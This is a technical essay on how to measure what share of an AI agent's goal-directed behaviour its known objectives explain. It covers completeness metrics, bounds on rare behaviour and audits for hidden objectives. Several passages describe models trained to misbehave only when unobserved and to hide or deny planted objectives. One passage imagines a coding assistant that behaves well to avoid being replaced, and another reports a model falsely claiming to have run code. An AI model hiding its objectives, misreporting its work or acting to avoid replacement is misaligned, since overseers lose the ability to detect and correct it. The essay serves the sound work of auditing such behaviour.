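Completeness doesn't distinguish goals from other patterns in the agent's behavior. If the researcher identifies the warm corner, her error drops to 25% and completeness rises to 83%. To reach 100%, she also has to describe the turning routine, which is a habit. Completeness measures how much of the agent's predictable behavior her theory explains, including habits. It is therefore better suited to the claim that known objectives explain most of what the agent does than to the claim that they explain all of its goal-directed behavior.

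The lookup table also depends on what she records. If it includes the agent's square and the position of the cheese but not which corner is warm, at worst it will get all 200 trips to the warm corner wrong, for an error of 35%. Completeness would then rise from 50% to 75%, although she knows no more about the agent. In one experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to imitate eight coin flips, then tried to predict the last flip from the other seven. A table based only on the number of heads achieved about 60% of the improvement of a table based on the whole sequence. With the smaller table as the benchmark, a model's completeness would look much higher.

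### How many situations, and which ones

A lookup table needs many examples of each situation. The lottery data contained nearly 180 answers per lottery. When Fudenberg and colleagues used only a tenth of their coin-flip data, which left about 17 examples of each starting sequence, the table's error was 0.2592, higher than the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time. Completeness would have been meaningless because its denominator would have been negative.

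An AI agent working on the open internet may never face the same situation twice, so a researcher could replace the lookup table with a machine learning model that generalizes between similar situations. But that model's error may be well above the best achievable, which would make the denominator too small and coverage too high, as an incomplete search for utility functions did in CliffWorld. For example, in an experiment on how people play a game they haven't seen before, a standard model mispredicted 49% of choices, against 66% for random guessing and 41% for the lookup table, so it was 68% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues also tried a method based on decision trees, which mispredicted 45%. With that as the benchmark, the standard model would have seemed about 81% complete.

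The figure also changes with the situations in the sample. The model of play assumes that some people choose at random, others choose the best response to random play, and the rest respond to a mixture of the less sophisticated players. Fudenberg and colleagues tested it on three overlapping sets of games:

| Games | Model's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action is always worse than another | 49% | 41% | 68% |
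| The best joint outcome lies outside what the model's players choose | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| One action is much the best against random play | 28% | 27% | 97% |

The theory is the same in every row. Someone who ran only the games in the last row would conclude that it was nearly perfect. Fudenberg and colleagues would ideally choose the most economically important situations, but they note that we may not know which those are.

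The same could happen in the maze. If the researcher had put the cheese in the warm corner throughout, it would also have predicted the 200 trips made for warmth, for a total of 750 of the 1,000 decisions. The adaptive decisions would then all look like trips to the cheese. A researcher can change coverage by choosing different mazes, without changing her definition.

### Objectives that would explain anything

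A high completeness figure is less impressive if the theory could have fitted any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this by trying to fit a theory to made-up data. For the lotteries with gains, the procedure was:

1. Generate 100 sets of random answers that obey some common-sense rules. For example, the value of a lottery has to lie between its two prizes, and making a prize larger can't lower the value.
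2. Fit the theory to each set as well as possible.
3. Divide its remaining error by the error of the naive guess.
4. Average the results.

This average is the theory's restrictiveness. It is 0 for a theory that fits every set of answers perfectly and 1 for a theory that fits no better than the naive guess. Prospect theory scores 0.29, so it was on average 71% complete on made-up answers. Its 95% on the real answers is only 24 percentage points higher.

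Restrictiveness also helps to decide which parts of a theory are useful:

| Version of the theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven value of money and distorted probabilities | 95% | 0.29 |
| Distorted probabilities only | 91% | 0.49 |
| Uneven value of money only | 18% | 0.81 |

Letting the value of an extra dollar vary adds four percentage points of completeness to the version with distorted probabilities, but makes it far more flexible. Anyone who adds another objective to explain an agent's behavior faces the same tradeoff.

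We can work out how quickly extra objectives make an explanation too flexible. Suppose a researcher counts a decision as explained if any of her objectives recommends it. If each objective recommends one of the four moves, independently of the others, then $k$ objectives will explain this share of the moves of an agent that moves at random:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k$$

One objective explains 25% of the random moves, two explain 44%, five explain 76% and ten explain 94%. So if a researcher reports that five objectives explain 80% of an agent's decisions, that is only slightly more than they would explain by chance. In practice, objectives often favor the same move, so the chance figure will be lower. She can estimate it by scoring her objectives on agents that move at random in the same mazes. Shah's utility function, which rewards whatever the agent does, would explain 100% of every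 such agent's moves.

Some objectives are much more flexible than others, so counting them isn't enough. The published version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (January 2026) gives an example in which the data are two numbers between 0 and 1. One theory says that the second number is larger than the first. Another divides the square of possible pairs into a fine checkerboard and allows only alternate squares. Each theory allows half of the possible data, but every point is close to an allowed square on the checkerboard, so that theory's restrictiveness is only about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the other. Similarly, a long list of very specific goals could rule out half of all behavior and still include a goal that nearly fits whatever the agent does.

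*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) shows that flexibility can also lead researchers to the wrong theory. Cueva simulated answers to lottery questions from people who followed expected utility theory, then compared that theory with a rival that also had two adjustable parameters. Two standard methods, which penalize a theory only for its number of parameters, picked the true theory in 48% of 10,000 simulations. The rival was more flexible and could often fit the noise better than the true theory could. A method that also accounted for how many different data sets each theory could fit picked the true one 99% of the time.

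Fitting a theory's parameters to the same data used to judge it can also give the theory an unfair advantage. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, therefore measures completeness by drawing parameters from a range that earlier studies made plausible, rather than fitting them to the sample. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had with fitted parameters, and expected utility theory kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of expectations, kept only 3%.

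The equivalent for an agent would be to use one set of mazes to fix its objectives and the strength of each, then measure coverage in another set. If the researcher estimates the strength of the agent's desire for warmth from the same 1,000 decisions she wants to explain, some of the coverage will come from fitting the estimate to those decisions. This effect is small when she adjusts one number, but larger when she has a dozen objectives and lets the agent's priorities vary with the situation.

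### What the percentage is a percentage of

The figures so far mostly count decisions. That is not the only option, and it tends to give the highest number. Take the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time when it has two possible moves:

| Unit | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Decisions above chance | (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) | 60% |
| Reduction in squared error | (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.25 | 36% |
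| Gain in log-probability | 0.19 / 0.69 | 28% |

The last row is the score of MacDermott and colleagues as a share of its maximum. All four rows describe the same mouse and the same objective. The first row includes credit for moves that a random mouse would also have made, and the second removes it. The squared error and the log-probability also reflect the uncertainty in a prediction of 80%, and the log-probability penalizes it more.

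Changing the top end of the scale has an even larger effect. The last three rows compare the cheese objective with a perfect prediction of every move, but perhaps nobody could predict when the mouse will go the wrong way. If so, the best possible predictor also gives a probability of 80%, and the cheese objective is 100% complete in any of these units. Cueva defines completeness this way for log-probability, as the fraction of the available compression that a model achieves. Compression is how much shorter the description of the data becomes when we use the model to encode it, and random variation limits how short it can get. The mouse's coverage is therefore 28% or 100%, depending on whether the scale ends at perfect prediction or at the best possible prediction.

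Counting correct guesses also misses any preference that changes how often an agent does something without changing its most common choice. The lopsided mouse, for example, goes toward the cheese more reliably when the cheese is on the left, but "toward the cheese" is the best guess on both sides. The cheese objective therefore does as well as the lookup table and is 100% complete by this measure, compared with 86% in log-probability.

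For the 1,000 decisions in the maze, the cheese objective explains 55% if we count decisions and 40% above chance. To calculate the log-probability, suppose that the model assigns probability 0.55 to the move toward the cheese and 0.15 to each of the others. The average gain over a random guess is then

$$\log 4 + 0.55 \log 0.55 + 0.45 \log 0.15 \approx 0.20$$

The maximum is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so coverage is about 15%. A researcher who wants to show that the agent is almost fully explained would prefer the 55% figure, while one seeking a larger grant might prefer the 15%.

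The unit can change whether a theory seems to work at all. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed judging a theory by its hit rate minus the share of possible outcomes it allows, so a theory that allows half of all outcomes must be right more than half the time to score above zero. Cueva applied both Selten's measure and compression to theories of how people choose whether to cooperate. The best theory that only named the allowed choices scored above zero on Selten's measure, but encoding the data with it made the description longer. Only versions that assigned a probability to each choice made the description shorter.

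The two measures can disagree. Suppose a mouse with two possible moves goes to the cheese in 12 of 20 trials. The hit rate is 60% and the theory allows half of the outcomes, so Selten's score, the difference between them, is +10 percentage points. Now suppose we model the mouse as seeking cheese with some unknown reliability and treat every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely in advance. This model assigns the exact sequence of results a probability of about 1 in 2.6 million, while coin flips assign it about 1 in 1 million. By this standard, the cheese objective explains the results worse than chance does, because the evidence for it is too weak to outweigh the added uncertainty about the mouse's reliability.

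### Decisions that matter more

All of these units treat one decision as equal to another, but we may care about some much more. Suppose that 40 of the agent's 200 trips to the warm corner take it past a sleeping cat, and we give each of those ten times the weight of an ordinary decision. The trips to the corner now weigh 160 + 400 = 560, and the trips to the cheese still weigh 400. Coverage of the adaptive decisions falls from 67% to

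$$\frac{400}{400+560} \approx 42\%$$

If the cat were on the way to the cheese instead, and 40 of the cheese trips passed it, coverage would rise to 79%. Weighting measures how much of the potentially harmful behavior we understand. Neither figure adds information about how often the agent pursues each objective.

A researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the results can raise or lower coverage a lot. Einsiedler faces a related problem with theories that apply to different kinds of situation, such as gains and losses. She divides the situations into domains, gives each a relevance weight, and counts a domain for a theory only if the theory claims to apply there. A theory can't gain completeness by claiming a domain where it predicts worse than the baseline.

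For an agent, the domains might be routine work and actions that are hard to undo, with the weights fixed before the measurement. The rule about claims needs care. An economist can reasonably say that her theory covers only gains, but a researcher who wants to account for all of an agent's objectives can't leave out situations where her explanation fails. She should at least report coverage for each domain separately, because an overall figure of 90% could combine 95% for routine work with 40% for deleting files.

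### Shares of behavior in a published study

Arghal and colleagues report several percentages for their grid-world agent that readers could easily confuse. The 82.5% of moves that were optimal on the decoded map is a share of all moves in the ordinary grids, including any made out of habit. The 57.9% that were wrong on the real grid but right on the map, and the 75% that headed for the useless key, are shares of the agent's mistakes. None of these is a share of the agent's goal-directed behavior, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

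These figures also depend on how the researchers average. The 57.9% is the average over five grid sizes. Grouping results from the same experiment by obstacle density gives an average of 61.1% over the five densities at which the agent made any mistakes. Both averages weight each group of grids equally, although the agent made far more mistakes in some groups than in others. In the smallest grids, 2.7% of its moves were wrong, compared with 21.3% in the largest. Pooling all the mistakes could give a different figure.

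The coverage figure also depends on whether it is corrected for chance. The agent's 66.6% in mazes without loops falls to about 55% after correcting for the 25% a random agent would get. A random agent would do better in open grids, so the same percentage is weaker evidence of a goal there.

### What a coverage report should disclose

A reader can't interpret a coverage figure without knowing the choices behind it. Most of them take only a sentence to state:

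1. The definition of goal-directed behavior, in enough detail for someone else to sort the same decisions. It should explain how the researcher treated habits, mistakes and false beliefs, and whether she applied the same test to the numerator.
2. The sample of situations, including how she chose them, how many decisions each contributed and which outcomes she moved or devalued.
3. The class of goals that she considered, including those that she tried and found no sign of. She should also report how much of a random agent's behavior her identified objectives would explain.
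4. The unit, any weights, and what 0% and 100% mean. If she averaged over groups of situations, she should say which groups.
5. The results under at least two definitions, preferably including one whose denominator doesn't depend on her list of goals.

For the agent in the maze, such a report might read: "Getting cheese explains 55% of 1,000 decisions and 67% of the 600 that changed when we moved the cheese or the source of warmth. We considered no other goals. Getting cheese would explain 25% of a randomly moving agent's decisions. We counted every decision equally, and we did not test for false beliefs." A reader who thinks the agent might also want water can see that the researchers did not consider that goal.

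## Can a high coverage figure rule out an unidentified objective?

An objective that nobody has identified can escape the coverage figure in three ways:

1. The definition excludes the behavior it drives, like the trips to the warm corner when the researcher moves only the cheese.
2. The behavior never occurs in the sample, like running from a cat that never appears.
3. The behavior looks like the pursuit of a known objective, like trips made for warmth when the cheese is always in the warm corner.

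Collecting more data in the same maze helps only with the sampling problem, and only if the objective does sometimes act there.

### Objectives that rarely act

Suppose an unidentified objective drives 1 in 10,000 of an agent's decisions, and the researcher examines 3,000. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the objective drove none of them is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3{,}000} \approx 74\%$$

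If she finds no unexplained decisions, she can also put an upper bound on how often the objective acts. If it acted in 0.1% of decisions, she would have only a 5% chance of seeing no case in 3,000. So if she sees none in 3,000, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For $n$ decisions the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$.

| Decisions examined | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 objective | Bound on the rate if she finds nothing |
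|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% |

An upper bound of 0.1% on the share of decisions that serve an unidentified objective may not be very reassuring. An agent that makes a million decisions a day could still make up to 1,000 a day that serve that objective.

The bound is also weaker than it looks if the decisions aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 decisions come from 100 runs of 30 decisions each, and the objective either acts throughout a run or not at all. The researcher then has 100 independent observations and can conclude only that the objective acts in fewer than about 3% of runs.

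She also has to recognize a case when she sees one. If her coverage is 95%, she has 150 unexplained decisions to check, and she may dismiss the one that matters as a mistake. If she would recognize only one case in five, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

Researchers can estimate how often rare behaviors occur without examining so many decisions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each of many queries is to produce a given behavior. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which lets them forecast the behavior for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs only 5% of the usual number of samples.

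Both methods need a target behavior, and a researcher looking for an unidentified objective doesn't have one. She could perhaps use "a goal-directed decision that no known objective explains" as the target, but the forecast would then be only as good as her definition of goal-directed behavior.

### Situations that nobody sampled

All these bounds apply only to situations like those in the sample. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) have to define a probability distribution over prompts before they can say how probable a severe behavior is. If the distribution gives no weight to situations with cats, the probability of running from a cat under that distribution is zero.

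For a language model, the equivalent of the cat may be a sign that nobody is watching. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their responses. For example, one model left out warnings about obvious dangers in that case. Five control models never learned to do this. The researchers tried ten kinds of attack on each model, with 100 responses per attack, and the hidden behavior appeared at indistinguishable rates in the models that had it and the controls.

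They could tell the models apart by training them further. They trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behavior but let the training change only a small, random share of its parameters. When that share was 5%, all five models with a hidden behavior picked it up more strongly than their controls. The method also worked on a behavior nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it didn't run. Training 5% of its parameters produced 64% as much of this behavior as training all of them, but produced neither of two comparison behaviors, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

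In another experiment, examples related to the hidden behavior only by topic were enough. An auditor therefore needs a rough idea of the behavior, but not of what triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Different objectives, same behavior

Even observing an agent in every situation it will ever meet may not settle what it wants. Suppose a mouse stands in a corridor three squares from some cheese, and each trial lasts until it gets there. Every step costs a little effort. One mouse values getting the cheese at 1. Another doesn't care about the cheese itself, but gains 1/3 from each step toward it and loses 1/3 from each step away. Any route to the cheese has three more steps toward it than away, so both mice get 1 minus the effort, and both walk straight there.

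If we now put a barrier in plain view just in front of the cheese and end the trial after a minute, the mouse that wants cheese has no reason to move, but the other mouse still walks up to the barrier. Before the barrier went up, "get the cheese" explained every move by both mice.

The two objectives differ by what researchers call potential shaping. We assign each state a number $\Phi$, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

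$$r'(s,s') = r(s,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, $\Phi$ is 0, 1/3 and 2/3 on the squares leading to the cheese and 0 at the cheese. The added terms cancel over the whole trip. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when an agent makes noisy choices, as MEG assumes, its behavior in one environment identifies its reward only up to a change like this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that we can also freely change the reward in situations the agent never reaches. So we can assign any attitude toward cats to the mouse that has never met one.

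These results assume that we know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without this assumption, many more objectives fit the agent's behavior.

An objective can also go unnoticed because pursuing a known objective helps achieve it. Arghal and colleagues cite the concern that a system with misaligned goals might behave well when that helps it. For example, a coding assistant that wanted above all to avoid being replaced might write excellent code for that reason. "Complete the task" would explain every decision it made until someone asked it to help install its successor, which would put the two objectives in conflict.

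### Bellot and colleagues' limits on prediction

If a researcher has identified the right objective, she might expect to be able to predict what the agent will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that often she can't. Their main results rest on three generous assumptions:

- The AI system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world.
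- In the environment where we observe it, that model correctly predicts the effects of every decision.
- We can observe the utility, a number between 0 and 1, as well as the situations and the effects of each decision.

So we know what the system wants, but we don't know its whole model of the world. Suppose that an outside change then fixes some variable at the value $z$. Bellot and colleagues prove that we can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if the worst case for some other decision $d$ is better than the best case for $d^*$. When the system sees nothing else about the situation, the condition is

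$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here $P_d(z)$ is how often the variable had the value $z$ under decision $d$ before the change, and $\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]$ is the average utility in those cases. We have no data on what fixing the variable does in the remaining cases, so the left side uses a utility of 0 for them and the right side uses 1.

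In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. A second drug will set every patient's blood pressure to a level that 40% of them already had. Among that 40%, treatment A always worked and treatment B worked half the time. We don't know how well the system expects the treatments to work on the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Treatment A could succeed in as few as 40% of all patients, and treatment B in as many as 80% (half of the first group and all of the second), so we can't rule out that the system will choose B. By the same calculation, we could rule it out if more than two-thirds of patients had already had that blood pressure.

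Observing the system in several environments narrows the range. But if we know only that something about a variable will change, and not how, we can't rule out any decision, however much data we have.

An unidentified objective makes it even harder to predict decisions in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that has learned to pursue a proxy, such as its own idea of a patient's health, instead of the utility we observe. If we assume nothing about how the proxy and the observed utility are related, we can't rule out any decision in a new environment. If we assume they are closely correlated, we get some limits, though weaker ones. Coverage of 100% in the old environment doesn't justify that assumption, because a proxy could have produced the same decisions.

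### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often they miss an objective by planting one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), teams had to find a model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With so few teams, this result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

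AuditBench provides many more attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, such as steering users toward emotional attachment or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They planted each behavior in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which made 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behavior was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

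| Investigator's tools or type of model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best tool, in which another model writes varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Easiest type of model, average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest type of model, average over tools | 22.2% |

The easiest models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from demonstrations and then undergone a stronger form of training against confessing.

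Some of the failures match the ways an objective can escape a coverage figure. One behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. The investigator rarely found this behavior in ordinary conversation, probably because the investigator rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When the investigator could make the model write the user's side of many conversations, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. Another model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this directly but mistook it for sycophancy.

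We can use these success rates to work out what a failed audit is worth. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and our audits find 58% of such objectives and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.42}{0.5 \times 0.42 + 0.5} \approx 30\%$$

With a success rate of 22.2%, it falls only to 44%. The investigator also had an advantage over a real auditor because it knew there was something to find.

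Planted behaviors may not be good stand-ins for objectives that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs are easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model. But planting can also make a behavior harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied 19 small models with planted quirks. One technique for reading likely words off a model's internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). If planting a behavior damages a model, a tool that works on undamaged models may fail on it.

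### Testing the definition

These audits test whether investigators can name a behavior, but planted objectives could also test a definition of goal-directed behavior. Nobody seems to have done this yet. It might work as follows:

1. Plant an objective in a copy of the agent, and check that the behavior appears when its trigger is present and not when the trigger is absent.
2. Record the copy's decisions in varied situations, including some with the trigger.
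3. Have someone who doesn't know about the planted objective sort the decisions using the definition.
4. Count how many of the decisions driven by the planted objective ended up in the denominator.

Suppose the known objectives drive 500 decisions and the planted one drives 100. If the definition of goal-directed behavior captures all of the first group but only 20 of the second, coverage will be 96% (500/520) instead of 83% (500/600).

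The result could also help to interpret the original agent's coverage. Suppose measured coverage is 99%, and the definition captures every decision driven by known objectives but only one in five of those driven by unidentified objectives. Then for every 99 explained decisions there are about five unexplained ones rather than one, and true coverage is about 95%. This correction assumes that the definition misses decisions driven by natural objectives as often as those driven by planted ones, which nobody can check without finding some natural objectives. It also can't help if the definition captures none of an objective's decisions.

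A definition that counted every decision as goal-directed would pass this test perfectly, so we also need a planted behavior that the definition should exclude. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built suitable models for another purpose. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following rules that depend on one to four of ten listed facts. A definition meant to separate goals from rules should exclude most of these decisions.

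MEG should be fairly easy to test in this way, because MacDermott and colleagues show that it can be estimated from recorded decisions for any utility function we specify. We could express the planted objective as a utility function and check that its score is higher in the copy than in the original. We could then check whether a search over a broad class of goals finds a similar objective when we don't specify the planted one. MEG's usual requirements, such as a simulation of the environment, would still apply.

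When we plant an objective in a model, we know what training data the model received but not what it learned to want. A model trained on demonstrations of emotional manipulation may want users to become attached to it, or it may just imitate the phrases, so a definition that leaves out those phrases may be right. We should therefore plant the objective by rewarding an outcome in many different situations, then move or devalue the outcome and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Testing a definition this way depends partly on another definition of goal-directed behavior, so the test is most useful for finding definitions that miss behavior almost any other definition would include.

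### What a low figure shows

A high coverage figure can't rule out an unidentified objective, however many decisions it includes, but low coverage can be evidence of one. If the denominator contains only decisions that adapt when their outcomes change, and the known objectives explain 67% of them, then either the agent has another objective or the researcher has misjudged one she knows about. A few well-tested unexplained decisions can be enough to show that the agent has another objective.

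A fall in coverage can also show a researcher where to look for an unidentified objective. Suppose a coding assistant makes 3,000 goal-directed decisions a week, and its known objectives explain about 96% of them. Its developers then give it access to email, and the next week's coverage is 88%. If the decisions are independent, chance alone would usually move the figure by less than one percentage point. The researcher finds that coverage of the 2,000 coding decisions is still 96%, so coverage of the 1,000 email decisions is 72%. She can then check whether the 280 unexplained email decisions tend to lead to the same outcome.

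The assistant may just be making more mistakes because email is new to it. To find out, she can pick an outcome that many of the 280 decisions lead to, such as a particular person receiving copies of messages, and block it in a test. If the assistant looks for another way to get the messages to that person, it probably has an objective that isn't on her list.
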